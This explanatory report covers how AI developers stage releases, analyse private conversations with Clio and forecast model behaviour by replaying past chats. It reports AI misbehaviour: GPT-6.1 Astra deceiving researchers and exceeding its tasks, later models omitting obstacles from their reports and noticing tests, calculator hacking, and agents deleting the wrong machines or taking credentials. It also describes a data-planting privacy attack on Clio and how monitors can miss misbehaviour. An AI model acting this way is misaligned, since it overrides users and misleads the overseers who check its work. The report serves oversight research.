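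Anthropic could learn little about misuse from Glasswing, because the partners were defending their own systems. It planned to base its threat intelligence and its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for defeating its safeguards, on its generally available models instead. It moved tests of user wellbeing and political bias to an appendix because so few people would use the model. This was sensible for a restricted release, but a developer that excludes criminals and distressed teenagers does not learn how its model will respond to them.

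### From a share of traffic to everyone

A developer can next send a small, random share of ordinary requests to the new model. These users do resemble later ones, and the developer can compare the new model with the old one to see whether errors, complaints or classifier alerts have risen. As with A/B tests, the developer sees only what it has chosen to measure. It could arrange in advance for the rollout to halt automatically if a limit is reached, such as a doubling of serious alerts.

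OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra by type of customer instead. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

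The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the strongest cyber functions at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through another programme, Daybreak Blue. This restriction was meant mainly to keep a dangerous capability from attackers, but it could also show OpenAI how often its safeguards obstructed legitimate security work. OpenAI expected this to happen more often at launch than it ultimately wanted.

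In a few days, developers can notice crashes or many false alarms, but not slow harms such as an attack that takes months to prepare. Short A/B tests have the same limit. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that even this short wait frustrated users, and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

General release brings in everyone else, including people who lie about their purpose. At this point a developer can stop individual tasks without stopping the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools. If the monitor flags an action as possibly unauthorised, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, while a task running in a customer's own software stops. But the monitor relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI found less likely to include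 incriminating information than its predecessor's. Alerts could therefore fall because Astra is behaving better or because the monitor is missing more misbehaviour.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI cancelled Astra's successor before its public release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less likely to avoid work, but fell short on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

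Stopping was easiest at this point because no customer had built anything around GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. Withdrawing a model that people already use is much harder, as OpenAI discovered when subscribers made it restore GPT-4o.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's statement on safety and alignment tipped it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on less evidence than that. But the cancellation came before launch, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would halt a rollout already under way, when customers are waiting and the evidence is still uncertain.

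After access to Anthropic's restricted models had begun, the US government used an export control directive to suspend Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and another model, Fable 5. According to notices on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval, and the next version, Mythos 5.1, remained limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

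OpenAI's cancellation applied to only one model in the GPT-6.1 series. On 26 October it published OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Subscribers to several paid plans had access from launch, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), although OpenAI tightened the default limits on cyber requests. OpenAI had been more cautious about access for its own staff. Before expanding internal use of Astra in its programming tool, it assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that can monitor and stop models' tasks.

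GPT-6.2 Astra still had trouble in one of the areas that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concern about how the cancelled model "communicates back to the user" about its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. They may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's stated reason for the cancellation included no pass mark, so a reader can't tell from it whether the new model met the old standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

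OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in deployment, good test results are less reassuring and the first weeks of real use matter more.

### Published conditions for the next step

Developers publish fairly detailed definitions of dangerous capabilities. Their conditions for widening access are much vaguer.

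| Step | Published condition |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview enters Anthropic's internal coding tools | A recommendation after 24 hours of checks, reviewed by research leaders |
| Models like Mythos Preview reach the public | "Far stronger safeguards", with no date or measurable test |
| OpenAI's long-running model returns to limited internal use | Tests of the new safeguards, with no required detection rate |
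| GPT-6 Astra reaches the public | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" |
| Astra's strongest cyber functions reach more defenders | None in the September announcement |

Anthropic says its decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It could therefore have released the model more widely without breaking that policy.

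Outsiders could check whether a developer had met its condition for expanding a release if the condition specified which faults count, how much use the developer must observe and how many faults would halt the rollout. Suppose a developer will tolerate at most one destructive action per 100,000 sessions. It would need to observe about 300,000 sessions without a destructive action to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below that limit. With 1,000 testers each running ten sessions a day, the stage would take 30 days.

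A numerical limit covers only faults that someone thought to count, so a developer would still need the freedom to stop for other reasons. The developer could finish those 300,000 sessions in three days by recruiting 10,000 testers, but it would learn nothing about harms that take a month to develop.

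## How do developers study millions of private conversations?

Developers study private conversations by having a language model summarise each one and then sorting the summaries into groups, so staff read about the groups rather than individual people. This aggregate usage analysis can reveal uses of a model that nobody thought to test. It has led Anthropic to ban networks of abusive accounts and to change how it trains Claude to give relationship advice. It is much worse at measuring how common a harm is than at finding new uses, and it can't show what people do after they close the chat.

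### One conversation's path through Clio

Anthropic built Clio, the best-documented system, to find patterns in Claude conversations without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The name is short for "Claude insights and observations".

Suppose Maureen Doyle, who keeps bees outside Ennis in Ireland, tells Claude that her neighbour Frank killed two of her hives by spraying his field on a windy day. She wants a letter asking him for €400. After Claude writes it, she asks for a softer version because she sees Frank every Sunday at Mass.

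Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. An ordinary program counts the messages, and a small, cheap Claude model answers questions that require reading, such as what task the user wanted done. The model is instructed to leave out private details. It might write, "The user wants a letter asking a neighbour to pay for livestock killed by pesticide." This summary omits the names, the town and the request to soften the letter.

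Another model converts this summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Maureen's summary ends up among requests for letters about barking dogs and broken fences. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so analysts would not see a cluster containing only her summary and those of four other beekeepers.

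A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from the cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast. It writes a title, such as "Write letters about disputes with neighbours", and a short description, again without private details. Claude then checks the description for anything identifying, and Clio removes clusters that fail. Finally, Clio arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, perhaps placing Maureen's under "Draft personal correspondence", which is itself under "Help with writing". An analyst can see how large the cluster is, which languages people used and whether it is growing, but can't open Maureen's letter.

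Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming an average length of about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Summarising the individual conversations accounts for $45 of that. The total comes to about a twentieth of a cent per conversation, so cost does not keep developers from studying them.

### How well Clio works

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised the conversations, grouped them, and matched each group to a topic. It placed 94 percent of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84 percent.

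This was an easier task than the one Clio is meant for, because the researchers gave it the list of topics to choose from, which an analyst searching for an unknown kind of misuse wouldn't have. The test conversations were also probably tidier than real ones. In a separate check, staff compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Most errors occurred when a long conversation covered several subjects and the summary left some out.

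A Claude-based grader checked privacy at three points in the process. About 10 percent of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. That fell to about 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The paper's main text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but an appendix table lists 25,000. The grader was right on 98 percent of 1,237 test examples, so it could have missed a few leaks. The audit is still reasonable evidence that leaks are rare when nobody is trying to cause one.

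Anthropic removes some of these protections when it uses Clio for safety work. It skips the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio". A company needs some version like this because it can't ban an account it can't identify, but the audit's reassuring results don't describe the version used for bans.

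### What Anthropic changed because of Clio

The clearest decisions to come from this kind of analysis concern coordinated abuse. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that in late September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier checking them one at a time would have missed the network. The Clio tool grouped the conversations into one large cluster, and staff investigated the accounts and removed them. The paper describes similar removals of accounts that ran sexual role-play from an identical prompt and of accounts that resold access to Claude. These cases are strong evidence that usage data led to decisions, though Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it removed or whether the spammers came back.

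The evidence that Clio's findings changed Anthropic's classifiers is weak, although Clio did find specific faults in them. Claude rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with how often the existing classifiers had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, programming questions about network security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also often missed sexual content when a user asked for a translation, and flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes.

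Anthropic says these findings help its safety systems flag only real violations. It doesn't identify a classifier it retrained or give error rates from before and after. Some of the errors may have been Claude's, since the researchers treated its ratings as correct.

Anthropic also used Clio to watch for surprises. In October 2024 it launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Tamkin and colleagues write that staff used the results to "refine our safety measures", but don't describe a measure that changed. Before the US elections that November, staff reviewed clusters of conversations about politics and removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material, which Anthropic prohibits. The removals, though again reported without numbers, are fairly strong evidence that Clio's results changed decisions,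 while the safety refinements are weak evidence.

Anthropic was therefore most specific about its smallest decisions, such as banning an account, which affects no one else and doesn't need agreement from the people who train the model. Evidence that aggregate analysis had changed a model wasn't published until 2026.

### What OpenAI learned about ChatGPT

In OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had models sort messages into categories chosen in advance, whereas Clio forms its own. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, but a news summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, gives it as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations.

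Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations, while programming was a small share. The proportion of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. OpenAI says that its researchers did not read any messages. They also used a secure "data clean room", which, according to United Nations University, answered only approved queries about groups of at least 100 users.

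Fixed categories make it easier to compare months, but researchers can only count the kinds of use they thought of in advance. The sample also excluded people who said they were under 18, logged-out ChatGPT users, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of economic value, which OpenAI emphasised, but they leave out some of the people who matter most for a study of harm.

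OpenAI's announcement doesn't link the study to any change in ChatGPT, but the company turned it into a continuing series of public statistics called Signals. By late October 2026, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covered messages up to September, though only from accounts that individuals manage themselves.

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published safety research on whether people become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues. In a separate trial, nearly 1,000 participants used ChatGPT for 28 days, some by text and others by voice, and answered questions about their loneliness and dependence.

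Very heavy users reported more dependence. The researchers had randomly assigned how people talked to ChatGPT, but not how much, so the chatbot may have made people dependent, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Even so, the researchers could ask the same people how they were a month later, which is impossible with chat logs alone.

The work had little influence on OpenAI's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update. In its postmortem on the update, about six weeks after publishing the work, OpenAI wrote that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its launch process. The company had recorded and studied the problem, but it had no process for bringing the finding into the meeting where staff decided whether to release a model. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future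 models.

### The guidance study that changed Claude's training

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000. A classifier found that in roughly 38,000 of them, or 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Three-quarters of those requests concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

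An automated grader then looked for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under pressure and kept its praise in proportion. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of the guidance conversations overall, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. Common patterns included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

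Anthropic chose to work on relationships because far more people ask about them. Relationship conversations made up 12 percent of guidance conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in 25 percent of them, so they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic ones. The researchers also looked for a cause and found that users pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent elsewhere. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without it.

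These findings changed how Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic identified how users had pushed Claude into agreeing, such as by criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users did the same things. During training, the model wrote two responses to each one, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic used these conversations to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

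Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in relationship guidance, and that both new models also improved on other subjects. To test them, it had them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Sycophancy is harder to avoid there than in a new conversation, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. However, Anthropic chose these conversations because the older models had done badly in them, which may make the new models look better by comparison.

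This is strong evidence that conversations led to a change in training, but weaker evidence that the change worked. Anthropic says many things differ between one model and the next, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new material. It could have found out by training two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship conversations and one without. The study also doesn't describe any training aimed at spirituality, which had the highest rate.

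### What the summaries leave out

The percentages in such studies depend on how often the grader is wrong. If Claude were sycophantic in 4 percent of guidance conversations, and the grader caught every case but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, the measured rate would be about 9 percent, more than double the true rate. Anthropic checked a small subset of the grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share, but the study's main text gives no error rate. Comparisons between subjects are safer if the grader makes similar mistakes in each, but it might not. For example, a grader that treats respect for someone's religious beliefs as flattery would inflate the figure for spirituality in particular.

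Cluster descriptions are even less reliable as a measure of harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Clio tends to "assume the worst". Clio's prompts favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude reinforces this tendency, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. The accuracy figures published in 2024 covered only conversation topics, and Anthropic cautions against citing them to support judgements about Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings.

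The studies also don't cover some customers' conversations. The results published with Clio excluded business customers. Anthropic (2026) has since included traffic from the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, in its Economic Index, a series about AI and work. Anthropic also excludes organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data, so it knows least about these customers.

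Removing small clusters hides rare events, which may be the most serious. If three people in a sample of a million ask for help with a poisoning, their conversations will disappear or end up in a larger cluster about chemistry. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Clio also assigns each conversation to one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of conversations on its chat service cover several topics.

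The largest gap is what happens after the conversation ends. Whether Maureen posts the letter, tears it up or finds that Frank has already left €400 in her letterbox, Clio will record the same request for a letter. In the guidance study, 22 percent of people mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional, but Anthropic could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. It proposes interviewing people afterwards. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported the first results of a survey that it links to respondents' use of Claude, along with a new system that samples conversations every day.

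### The argument over privacy

Clio's protections are heuristic, meaning that they rest on several imperfect filters and no mathematical guarantee. The best-known guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, M is the analysis, and S is any set of possible results. When ε is close to zero, each result is almost as likely with Maureen's data as without it, so nobody can learn much about her from the result. Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise to counts. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy difficult to apply to descriptions written in ordinary language, and relied on layers of filters and testing instead.

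In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could defeat the filters. They built their own copy of Clio rather than attacking Anthropic's live system, then loaded it with 1,000 public conversations and added invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations that Clio was likely to group with the target's. These were written to make Clio reveal the target's illness in its description of the cluster.

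With Claude models running the copy, the attacker correctly named the illness of 39 targets out of 100, compared with 22 by guessing from the facts already known. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description gave the illness away, named 17 and was right every time. The attack worked much less well as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 in the copy, it exposed 2 percent of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The researchers ran these tests without Clio's final privacy check, but they examined the check separately and concluded that it misses major leaks.

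When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and told them it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its 2026 appendix, Anthropic says planting conversations is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It doesn't announce which weeks a study covers until afterwards, and it samples at random from a very large volume of traffic. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, an attacker has to plant about a thousand for each one sampled, and the target's own conversation probably won't be sampled anyway.

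Anthropic also hired outside testers from Imperial College London to examine a set of clusters before publication. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and they failed to identify any user. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the tool. In response, Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

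Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit could not have ruled out their attack. The testers worked from finished clusters, so they could not plant anything beforehand. The critics also point out that outside researchers who help design a study, or people they know, could learn its questions in advance.

Published clusters currently seem to pose little danger to most users, because Anthropic's samples are large and its staff review the descriptions before release. But this protection depends on an attack taking more effort than it is worth, which makes it weaker than a mathematical guarantee, particularly for someone whose medical history would interest an employer or a former partner. Anthropic also wants to open the system to more outsiders.

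### Outside researchers get limited access

The clusters that the Imperial team examined came from a pilot programme. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside groups each used Clio, which the company had renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. They chose their own questions and were free to publish unflattering results. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

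The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, but these results rely on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would have taken without it. Anthropic reports no changes to Claude resulting from the three studies.

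The outside researchers never saw a raw conversation, and they had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude traffic, so some questions that worked on it produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations. Anthropic withdrew one set of results from the Oxford study because it suspected that a badly worded question had spoiled them. It also altered or removed less than 5 percent of the clusters in each study, told the researchers why, and published what remained.

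These are new studies by independent researchers, but they don't count as replications of Anthropic's earlier findings because Anthropic drew the samples, ran the analysis on its own computers and supplied the model that read the conversations. Any systematic error in how Claude summarises conversations would affect both the researchers' results and the company's. To check the 25 percent figure for relationship advice, a researcher would need conversations from another source, perhaps users willing to download and donate their own, and human readers to grade at least some of them.

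## Can past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

Developers can use past conversations to estimate how often a new model will show common faults. OpenAI does this by giving an unreleased model real messages that people sent to its predecessor, then grading the answers. The forecasts are usually close, but a few have been badly wrong, and the method can't measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI says it has used the method in launch decisions, though in the cases it describes in detail, it went ahead with the launch after seeing the forecast.

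### Searching for faults that nobody has listed

Developers can count only the faults they know to look for. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations mainly by topic, which shows what people use a model for but not necessarily where it failed them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more direct search at OpenAI. A reasoning model finds past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, judges whether ChatGPT did something to cause this, and quotes the evidence. Models also cluster the diagnoses so that staff can see which faults recur.

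In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether it should clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user later reported that all their data was gone. The mistake would have been hard to spot from the code alone, because the user might have wanted whole rows removed. In another conversation, ChatGPT told the user it would keep working in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before ChatGPT said it could not work in the background.

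Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Focusing on these conversations narrows the search only modestly. If 1 percent of other conversations contained a violation, 2 percent of these would, and a judge would have to read about 50 of them to find each violation.

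More capable models make better judges. OpenAI tested several on examples that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 was better than o3, an older OpenAI model, at finding real faults without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than the even older o1. The more capable judges also came closer to the experts' ratings of how serious each fault was.

The search only works when somebody becomes unhappy, so it would rarely have found people who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery. A judge caught one possible romance scam only because the user's pleas for a gift card, which ChatGPT was polishing, sounded like distress. The search also comes too late to help the people in the conversations. For example, the user with the Excel macro had already lost the data by the time a judge read about it.

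### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Deployment simulation is meant to find such faults before release. OpenAI introduced it in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

Suppose Priya is organising a school trip and asks ChatGPT how much 23 coach tickets will cost at £18.40 each. GPT-5.2 answers, and she then asks about packed lunches. OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4, which it hasn't released yet, would have handled the same conversation.

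A program picks Priya's ticket question at random from recent messages. It deletes GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and GPT-5.4 writes a new answer. Once OpenAI has done this for a large sample, an automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the company's list, and staff add any that matter. For each behaviour on the list, staff finalise the instructions for a grader, another model that checks whether an answer shows that behaviour. The share of new answers it flags is the forecast for that behaviour. After release, the same grader checks a sample of GPT-5.4's real answers, and staff compare the two rates.

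OpenAI could use Priya's chat only if her settings let the company use her data to improve its models, and it would first automatically remove identifying details. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining conversations.

The simulation also stops after a single answer. If GPT-5.4 gives Priya the wrong total, the simulation doesn't show whether she would notice or book the coach anyway. In preliminary experiments, longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

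### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the reasoning versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved prohibited or unsafe content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance with an outside research archive. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

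They measured accuracy mainly by multiplicative error:

error = max(forecast ÷ actual rate, actual rate ÷ forecast)

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5, where 1 is a perfect forecast. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, an error of 1.5 means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. This measure suits rare faults. If OpenAI forecasts 1 in 100,000 and the true rate is 10 in 100,000, the forecast is wrong by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but users would encounter ten times as many cases as OpenAI expected.

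The largest errors were roughly ten times the median. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, for a fault called calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. The model was predicted to encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 32.1, about three times as high. OpenAI had promised months earlier to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

OpenAI pre-registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4, but only the first came before the model's release. The researchers filed that set on 6 March. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks. The revised forecasts were still a fair blind test because nobody on the team had looked at the results yet. But anyone deciding whether to launch GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

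Neither version was significantly more accurate overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues explain that this assumption was hard to beat because many rates barely changed between the two models. But eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation's predictions were closer for eight of those.

That is a reasonable defence, because large changes matter most, but before a launch a safety team knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change. The paper's figures show eight behaviours for which the final forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about the results of tools would triple, from 65 to about 200 per 100,000 answers. It also predicted that made-up facts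 would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels some errors the two simulations share.

The method predicted changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three launches, the rate of some prohibited content changed by at least 1.5 times in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. OpenAI chooses difficult prompts because they cause trouble, so they reveal little about ordinary use. It still relies on them to test for severe faults that ordinary conversations rarely provoke.

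To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live version, a mismatch they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports median errors of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour from the same check on GPT-5.5.

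These figures don't measure how accurate the graders are. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast and the measured rate could both be 10 in 100,000 when the true rate is 20. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier work, but they often need to read the model's written reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake, so they would become less reliable if future models' reasoning revealed less.

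### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In Priya's case, it would have typed 23 × 18.40 into the tool and presented the total as something it had looked up. The total might well be correct, but she would wrongly believe it came from a source. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking.

Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations during the period. They simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using conversations with GPT-5, and found that their automated auditor would have detected calculator hacking before launch. GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour when it wrote new answers, so the old conversations didn't need to contain it.

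This is the best evidence that deployment simulation can find unknown faults, but it is a single case, the researchers already knew about it, and the fault was fairly common. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They concluded that any kind it missed occurred in at most about 3 of every 100,000 answers, but this assumes the auditor notices anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

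Finding a fault also proved easier than predicting how common it would be. The forecast rate of this fault for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 in every 100,000 answers, down from 11 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 35.2.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent's session is harder to replay than a chat because the agent may open files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times during one task. OpenAI can't easily restore all those systems to their earlier state. It also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the model might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

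OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools. If the agent calls a tool to run a program, this simulator can run it on a copy of the code as it stood at the time. For other calls, it can use the original session, a database of past requests and replies, and read-only versions of network services.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. Without any of this extra information, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6 percent of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds against a judge based on GPT-5.4. In later simulations for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the rate was about 42 percent, so the newer judge could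 sometimes tell the difference.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI used the method on its own employees' coding tasks. In the simulation, Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use of Sol. In one real session, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work.

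The agreement between the simulation and the monitoring is encouraging. But some of the replayed tasks came from employees already using an earlier version of Sol, so OpenAI wasn't predicting the new model's behaviour from the old model's conversations alone.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for login credentials. In one simulated task, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service to read Slack messages.

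A low rate in employees' coding tasks is weak evidence of a low rate in unusual work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were attempting extremely difficult cybersecurity problems, which are unlike ordinary coding tasks.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Replaying real conversations is useful partly because they don't look like tests. Models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

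Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify whether conversations were tests. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of those in each group of conventional tests. It relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out what ChatGPT could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

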